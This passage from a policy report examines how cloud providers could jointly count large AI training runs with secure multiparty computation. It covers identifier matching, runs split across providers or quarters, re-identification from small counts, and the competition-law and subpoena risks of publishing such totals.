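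A trusted collector has an advantage here because an employee can check a doubtful match by phone. Many countries already rely on trusted bodies to link confidential records. *Labeled Delegated PSI and its Applications in the Public Sector* (2025) gives the US Census Bureau and France's statistics institute as examples, and notes that these bodies want privacy technology to reduce their own risks. With MPC, the providers must settle doubtful cases before they submit their lists, without telling one another which customers they are discussing. A neutral registry could assign identifiers, but it would learn who the providers' customers were.

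Better identifiers don't help against a customer that lies. Heim and colleagues write that customers can fake much of the information cloud companies collect, and that websites already offer AI-generated identity documents. A developer could set up two companies with different nominal owners and rent from A through one and from B through the other. The servers would compare two different codes and correctly find no match. The size of the bill makes this disguise harder to maintain, because a provider should want to know where the money comes from. Running about 38,000 H100s for 90 days takes 82 million chip-hours, which would cost $164 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

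Resellers can cause double counting even when everyone is honest. Suppose C owns chips that B rents and resells to Y, and both B and C report Y's 8 units. Neither provider would count a large run on its own, but if the servers match the two reports, they add 8 and 8 to get 16 and count a large run that never took place. The group could avoid this by having only the firm that holds the final customer's contract report the usage.

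That rule fails if the reseller is outside the group. C would know only the reseller's name, so five customers using 3 units each would look like one customer using 15. C would have to obtain the reseller's customer list or leave those chip-hours out.

A provider's own models need an entry too, although they have no customer account. Google would have to list its AI laboratory as if it were a customer. Meta would have to join as a contributor and report training on its own chips under the same identifier that Google and CoreWeave use when Meta rents from them. If Meta stayed out, the count would miss any Meta run that was large only when Meta's own chips and rented chips were added together. A provider could also omit its own laboratory's entry, and the other providers could discover this only through an audit.

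### Runs that last longer than a quarter

A run split over time can also fall below the threshold. If W trains one model from November to February and uses 6 units before New Year and 5 after, neither quarter's sum exceeds 10. The same happens if W trains the first part at A, copies the unfinished model to B and continues there.

The servers could keep each customer's past amounts in secret-shared form and compare the sum over the last four quarters with the threshold. They would also store a hidden mark once W's sum passed 10, to avoid counting W again every quarter. But the operators would have to keep customer data for a year instead of deleting it after each count, so a later leak would expose more. Over a longer period, several small projects are also more likely to add up to what looks like one large run.

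Alternatively, providers could report a run's total compute only when the run ends. This needs no stored shares if all of the run's providers report in the same quarter. But when W moves from A to B, A may think the run has ended while B thinks a new one has begun.

Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also measure how fast a customer can compute. Completing 10^26 operations in 90 days requires about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second. The servers could add up the speeds available to a customer at all providers and compare the total with that rate, even if the customer had only just started. This would identify customers able to carry out a large run, whether or not they were doing so.

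### One customer with several runs

The example so far assumes that each customer trained only one model. But W might have used 6 units for a language model at A and 5 for a video model at B. Neither run is large, yet the servers would count one large run. X might have trained two models, with 12 and 14 units. Both runs are large, but the servers would again count only one.

Matching customers across providers gives the number of customers whose combined training compute exceeds the threshold. A customer's total is only an upper limit on the compute used in any single run, so if the lists are complete and the identifiers correct, at most this many customers had a large run. The number of large runs could be higher or lower than this count.

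To count runs, the providers would need an identifier for each one. A customer could create a long random code when it started training and give it to every provider involved. Unlike a company's name, the code would be impossible to guess. An honest customer has little reason to refuse, but one that wants to hide a run can give each provider a different code. Run codes therefore prevent accidental double counting but not deliberate splitting.

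Network records could provide some independent evidence. If A and B are training one model at the same time, their machines have to exchange updates regularly. If the customer moves an unfinished model from A to B, A should see a large outgoing transfer and B an incoming one soon afterwards. Providers already measure traffic in and out of their clusters, and Heim and colleagues write that its volume and timing can indicate whether outside machines took part in a run. The customer could disguise the connection by sending the data through a storage company or adding a delay. Large transfers can also be innocent, such as backups or copies of a training dataset.

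The group could publish both a count of customers and a count of coded runs. Readers would at least know what each number measured, though publishing both would reveal more than publishing only one.

### What a count of one or two reveals

A small count can identify someone even if the matches stay hidden. If the published count is one and X knows it carried out a large run, X learns that none of its competitors did so at any participating provider. A and B, which host X, learn the same.

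A count of two can reveal how a customer divides its business. A knows that X is above the threshold, so one other customer must be too. If A has good reason to think that no customer besides X and W is close to 10 units, it can infer that the other one is W. A supplied W with 6 units, so it can conclude that W bought more than 4 from a rival.

A dishonest provider could also use the count to investigate a particular company. Suppose C wants to know whether Y trains anything elsewhere, and falsely reports 10 units for Y. Y has 8 units at B, so its sum rises to 18 and the count goes from two to three. If Y had trained nothing elsewhere, its sum would be exactly 10, which is not above the threshold, and the count would stay at two. C needs to predict the count without its false report, which is easiest when the count is small. The risk of an audit would be the main deterrent.

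Random noise distorts a count of customers less than it distorts the sum of FLOP, because one customer can change the count by at most one. With the privacy parameter ε at 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4. A count of 40 would remain useful, but a count of two could easily appear as zero or four. This much noise protects only individual customers. A provider that hosts ten large runs could change the count by up to ten, so hiding its contribution would take ten times as much noise.

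The providers could instead publish a range, such as "fewer than five", for low counts and give exact numbers only from five up. The servers can check whether the count is below five with one more secure comparison before they reveal anything. X would no longer learn from a count of one that it was alone, but the public could not tell a quarter with no large runs from a quarter with four.

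## What competition law and government powers change

A protocol can hide every provider's figure and still produce a total that the providers cannot lawfully share. Competition authorities look at what rivals can do with information, regardless of how the servers computed it. Governments can also demand the records behind the figures, and MPC does not protect those records.

### How a total can help rivals coordinate

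Market coordination means that competitors jointly keep prices up or capacity down, through an agreement or a tacit understanding. The OECD background note *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) explains that coordinating firms must reach a common understanding, notice when a firm breaks it, and be able to punish that firm.

A published industry total mainly helps a provider notice when rivals are taking its business. Suppose provider A's training compute falls from 40 units to 34. If the industry total falls from 100 to 85, A still has 40% of the market and can attribute its loss to weak demand. If the total stays at 100, A knows that a rival has taken its business, perhaps by secretly cutting prices. A can then retaliate by cutting its own prices, even without knowing which rival was responsible, and the fear of this makes every provider less willing to undercut the others.

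The OECD cites a 2020 model by the economists Awaya and Krishna in which even aggregate sales figures can sustain near-perfect coordination if firms can infer enough about their rivals from them. In a 2022 model by Spector, early exchanges of unverified, self-reported sales figures can also support coordination in markets where reliable data arrive only later.

The same applies to capacity. If the five providers had secretly agreed to keep their total at 100 units, an exact total of 105 would show that at least one had exceeded its quota. Rounding to the nearest 20 units would still give 100, so coarse rounding makes such an agreement harder to enforce as well as protecting individual figures.

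Publishing information to everyone doesn't necessarily prevent the harm. In the 1990s Denmark published the prices that individual firms charged for ready-mixed concrete in three regions, hoping to increase competition. Average prices rose by 15–20% within a year, and the country later dropped the publication requirement. Individual prices like these are much more useful for coordination than an industry total.

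The cloud market worries regulators because it has few large sellers, new ones need enormous investments, and outsiders know little about how providers use their chips. But coordination is difficult because demand is growing quickly, providers differ greatly in size, and large training contracts are harder to compare than loads of concrete. A quarterly total alone is therefore unlikely to let providers form a stable understanding to coordinate, but it could help those that already had one.

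### The former American safety zone

For almost three decades, American companies had a simple test for surveys of this kind. In 1996 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, issued policy statements for health care that included a "safety zone" for exchanges of price information. The agencies would not normally challenge a survey inside the zone, though one outside it was not automatically illegal.

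Health Law Advisor's *DOJ Withdraws Long-Standing Support for Antitrust Enforcement Policy Statements in Health Care* gives the conditions for sharing fee information, and WilmerHale's *To Share or Not to Share* (2023) adds that recipients must not be able to identify the source of particular data. The table applies these conditions to the five-provider example.

| Condition | Five-provider total |
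|---|---|
| A third party manages the survey | Met if outside organisations run the servers, doubtful if the providers do |
| The data are more than three months old | Met if a total for January to March appears in July |
| At least five firms contribute to each statistic | Met, with none to spare |
| No firm accounts for more than 25% of a statistic | Not met, because A has 40% and B has 30% |
| Recipients cannot identify the source of particular data | Doubtful, because B may be able to estimate A's figure closely |

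To bring A's share down to 25%, the total would have to be at least 160 units. New members would have to contribute 60 units, more than B, C and D together. If the revenue shares used earlier are a guide to the real market, Amazon and Microsoft would both exceed the limit, and Google would be just below it.

The zone was written for health care, but according to WilmerHale, a 2014 FTC statement applied the framework generally, and the Justice Department cited it in guidance to other industries. The department withdrew its support in February 2023, and the FTC followed later that year.

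Doha Mekki, then a senior official in the department's Antitrust Division, explained the reasons in a speech quoted by the National Law Review. She said that algorithms could work out competitors' strategies from old, aggregated data, and questioned whether five participants and a three-month delay were still enough. She added that some harmful conduct had met most or all of the zone's conditions, and that companies had applied the zone to industries it was not designed for. The zone was not designed for cloud computing either.

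Competitors lost a second source of reassurance in December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, according to DLA Piper's *DOJ and FTC seek public input on new competitor collaboration guidelines* (2026). The guidelines had presumed that a collaboration was lawful if the participants together had no more than 20% of the market.

*Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026), from the technology-policy think tank ITIF, argues for restoring the 20% rule because collaborations are common and rarely harmful. Clear limits do save honest firms from expensive uncertainty, but this one wouldn't help hyperscalers because the three largest alone have far more than 20% of the market.

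### American law in 2025 and 2026

Without the safety zone, the providers would have to rely on the general law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat price-fixing as illegal in itself. They generally judge an exchange of information that is separate from price-fixing under the "rule of reason", examining whether it harms competition in the relevant market.

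The Justice Department filed statements of interest in two private lawsuits in early 2026. Such statements may influence a court but do not bind it. The February statement concerned a case against four producers of frozen potato products and the data platform they used. McDermott's *DOJ clarifies stance on information-sharing practices with statement of interest* reports the department's position that even aggregated, anonymised and backward-looking exchanges are not presumed lawful. The department made a similar argument in March in a case about turkey producers. *Recent DOJ settlements, statements provide guidance to manage information sharing antitrust risk* reports its argument that legality depends on whether an exchange "tends to suppress competition", whatever the format of the data.

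The Justice Department's proposed settlement with Agri Stats, the data company in the turkey case, is the most detailed indication of what the department might accept. Agri Stats collected prices, output and costs from meat processors and sent them detailed comparisons, but refused to sell the reports to meat buyers. The government sued in 2023 and proposed the settlement in May 2026, subject to court approval. The department says the settlement would stop Agri Stats from reporting non-public prices or individual companies' production data, and would make most of the remaining reports available to buyers.

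Under the settlement described in WilmerHale's *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026), data would have to be at least 45 days old on average, and data that reflect production decisions would have to concern decisions made at least 90 days earlier. If training volumes counted as production decisions, the cloud providers would have to wait about three months after each quarter ends. Agri Stats would also have to conceal which processors contributed to a figure and how many there were. Cloud providers could hardly do this, because the few possible contributors are well known.

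The settlement would bind only Agri Stats, but other cases involve similar limits. In November 2025 the department proposed a settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents to landlords. Under its terms, RealPage could no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to calculate current rents, and could train its models on such data only if the data were at least 12 months old.

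In February 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC asked for comments on new guidance for collaborations, including how competitors share information and data. They had not issued the guidance by late May. Until they do, the cloud providers could describe their plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge it. The letter would be worth having before anyone writes the software, because it might determine how long the statistics are delayed, how they are rounded and who can take part.

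### European rules

Article 101 of the European Union's founding treaty prohibits agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. A concerted practice is cooperation that replaces the normal risks of competition without amounting to an agreement. In 2023 the European Commission revised its guidelines on horizontal cooperation (cooperation between competitors).

HSF Kramer's *Overview of the EU Commission's guidance on information exchange* (2023) explains that, under the guidelines, aggregated data is less risky than individual data if nobody can attribute it to a particular company. But the European Union's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026), a submission to the OECD, warns that even aggregated data may help firms coordinate in a "tight and stable oligopoly", a market with a few established sellers. The hyperscaler market has few sellers, though its rapid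 growth makes it less stable.

The 2010 European guidelines treated individual data more than a year old as historical and therefore fairly safe. The 2023 version sets no fixed limit, but data may count as historical if they are several times older than the industry's average contract or pricing cycle. If cloud contracts lasted one year on average, providers might wait three years before publishing. If the industry's compute tripled every year, the published total would then be less than 4% of the current one. The guidelines do not require such a delay for every total, but providers that relied on age alone would publish totals too old to be much use for tracking current compute.

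Capacity is also sensitive in European law. The European Union notes that courts have treated exchanges of information about individual companies' current and future production capacity as restrictions "by object", which are harmful enough that the authority does not have to prove their effects. A past total is much less direct, but comments on it could still cause legal trouble. If a provider responded to a high total by announcing that the industry had built too much and should slow down, its rivals might take this as an invitation to coordinate. The Commission is already investigating whether companies reveal their strategies to competitors in earnings calls and press releases.

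If the Commission found that the total was restricting competition, the providers could still defend it under Article 101(3). They would have to prove that it created real efficiencies, that consumers gained more than they lost, that no less restrictive method would work, and that substantial competition remained. An exact total would be hard to defend as the least restrictive method if a rounded one served the same purpose.

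### Portuguese banks and Spanish cigarettes

Whether an information exchange is illegal depends on the data and on what the authority has to prove, as a Portuguese banking case shows. In 2019 the Portuguese competition authority fined fourteen banks a total of €225 million for exchanging information about loans over many years, including how much each bank had lent and its future credit spreads, the margins that banks add to a base interest rate. The authority did not claim that the banks had agreed on prices. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed in 2024 that such an exchange can be illegal by itself, because knowing a rival's future margin removes uncertainty about how it will compete. The data were specific to each bank and partly about the future, and the lending markets were concentrated.

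In 2019, the Spanish competition authority ruled that three cigarette manufacturers, Philip Morris, Altadis and JTI, had acted unlawfully by receiving detailed daily sales data from Logista, the dominant wholesaler. A Spanish court annulled the decision in 2025. According to the OECD, the court objected that the authority had not shown how the market would have developed without the exchange. Some of the supposed effects had also appeared where companies no longer had access to the data, and the court considered the daily figures mainly useful for logistics.

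A quarterly compute total would be older and much less detailed than the cigarette data, and would contain no plans. An authority would therefore probably have to prove harmful effects, which the Spanish case shows can be difficult. The providers would have a far weaker case if they added forecasts of next quarter's training or separate totals for each region.

### What customers and new entrants gain

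Public totals can also strengthen competition. A new cloud provider has to spend heavily on chips and buildings before it knows whether enough customers will come. The OECD writes that aggregated data on demand trends or capacity use can reduce this uncertainty and encourage investment. A bank might agree to finance a new data centre if the totals showed several years of growing demand for training. A large developer could also use the totals to judge whether a provider's claim of a shortage was plausible.

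This argument requires the total to reach people outside the group. The government objected to Agri Stats partly because buyers could not obtain reports that their suppliers used in negotiations. European authorities have a related concern that companies excluded from a useful exchange may be unable to compete with its members. Publishing the compute total to everyone at the same time, for free, would meet both objections.

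Even when everyone can see the total, a provider learns more from it because it can subtract its own figure to get its rivals' combined figure, while a customer or new entrant learns only the size of the market. The case for publication is therefore strongest when the total shows investors and customers the general trend but is too coarse and late for such subtraction to be of much use. A count of large training runs may be safer still, because it reveals little about spare capacity.

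The courts have accepted that some exchanges of information between competitors benefit customers. In Asnef-Equifax (2006), the Court of Justice ruled on a Spanish credit register that competing lenders used to share information about borrowers. The OECD reports that the Court accepted the register because better information about risk could improve the credit market. The cloud providers would have to make an equally specific case that their exchange benefits customers. General benefits to AI policy might persuade a legislature, but competition law is mostly concerned with the people who buy the product.

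### Subpoenas for records and shares

A government that wants an individual provider's figure can usually bypass the cryptography by ordering the provider to hand it over. In the United States, a subpoena can generally require a provider to produce documents that it possesses or controls. Commercial secrecy is not a complete defence, although a court can narrow an excessive demand or limit who sees the documents. The Justice Department can issue a similar order, a civil investigative demand, when it suspects a breach of antitrust law.

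The obvious target for investigators is the provider itself. After splitting its 40 units into shares, provider A still has its bills and machine logs, and probably a note of the figure it submitted. The commitments and supporting files that make audits possible would also help investigators confirm that they had the figure A reported.

Investigators could also seek A's shares from the server operators. They would need the shares from all three operators with additive sharing, or from any two under Shamir's scheme with a threshold of two. An operator that received a valid order could not refuse merely because its own share looked meaningless. Using operators in different countries would make the shares harder to obtain, since investigators might need help from foreign courts, but it would not protect A's own records.

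A reporting law goes further than a subpoena. It can require every provider to calculate new figures regularly and give them to an agency, even if nobody suspects wrongdoing. It could also require the operators to keep their shares. It is less certain whether a court could order operators to rewrite their software to reveal one provider's figure without a law that clearly allowed this.

Only the law can limit these powers, and census law offers a precedent. In St. Regis Paper Co. v. United States (1961), the Supreme Court allowed the FTC to demand a company's own copies of confidential reports the company had sent to the Census Bureau. Congress amended the law the following year to protect such copies. A similar statute could protect the providers' submissions and shares from other uses. Investigators could still obtain ordinary billing records unless the statute covered them too, which would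 be much harder to justify.

### What deleting the shares achieves

If the operators delete the shares after computing each total, neither a later subpoena to them nor a later break-in will produce anything useful. With additive sharing, only one of the three operators needs to delete its shares properly, but with a threshold of two, at least two must. Each operator should also delete its backups and the keys it used to receive the shares, in case someone recorded the encrypted messages.

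Operators have to delete shares by a routine agreed in advance, because an operator that destroyed them after learning of an investigation could be guilty of obstructing it. Nobody can prove that an operator kept no secret copy, so the providers would still depend on the honesty of at least one operator. Deletion would also rule out uses that need old shares, such as following a training run across several quarters.

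Deletion has no effect on the original records, which the providers must keep for customers, accountants and tax authorities. It therefore protects a provider best against thieves, dishonest operators and governments that have power over the operators but not over the provider. It gives little protection from the provider's home government.

The group should keep records of how the scheme worked, such as the program, the rules and the meeting minutes. These contain no provider's figures, and they would help the providers show a competition authority that they discussed only the statistic.

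### Voluntary schemes and legal mandates

Providers could start a voluntary scheme without waiting for legislation, but the largest would have a good reason to stay out. In the five-provider example, A, the largest, can subtract its own 40 units from the total of 100 and learn that its four rivals trained 60 units between them. If A stays out, the others publish a total of 60, so A learns the same about them and they learn nothing about A.

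Without A, the group has only four contributors, B accounts for half the total, and the published figure omits 40% of the industry's training. If A leaves after taking part for some time, everyone can also estimate its past training from the drop from 100 to 60. The group might want to publish a new series that excludes A from the start, but comparing it with the old totals would reveal A's past figures exactly.

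The others could give the total only to firms that contribute. This would stop A from free-riding, but it would resemble the "give-to-get" policy that the government held against Agri Stats, and it would deprive customers and new entrants of the benefits that might justify the exchange. Or all five could agree that the servers will compute the total only after everyone has submitted. A would then have to contribute to learn anything, but any provider could block the statistic by withdrawing. The absence of a small provider matters much less, since the total without E would be 95.

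A legal mandate would make providers participate, at least where the law applied and the penalties were large enough. All five companies that Epoch AI groups as hyperscalers are American, so US law alone could cover the owners of most of the world's AI compute. The law could also require audits and punish false reports. It would have less effect on foreign providers, and customers who wanted to stay out of the statistic could move some of their training to those providers.

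A mandate would also change the providers' position under competition law. The European Union says the prohibition in Article 101 does not cover information exchanges required by law, but still applies if a government merely encourages companies to share information or lets them decide what to share. A minister's request for a voluntary compute total would therefore not protect the providers. Even under a mandate, they should exchange only what the law requires. In the United States, they would need to check whether the statute gave them an exemption.

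Legal immunity doesn't remove the economic risk, as the Danish government's publication of concrete prices showed. The OECD recommends that competition authorities advise on disclosure rules before governments adopt them, including how often firms must disclose information and in how much detail.

The law would also have to specify what the government may see. The government could collect every provider's figure, as Massachusetts does with workforce reports, and publish only the total. Alternatively, the law could require providers to submit secret shares to independent operators and forbid agencies to demand individual figures except in defined circumstances, such as an audit or a criminal investigation. MPC would then be useful even under a mandate, because it would protect the figures from rivals and from routine official use. Foreign customers would still have to trust the government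 not to change the law or interpret the exceptions broadly.
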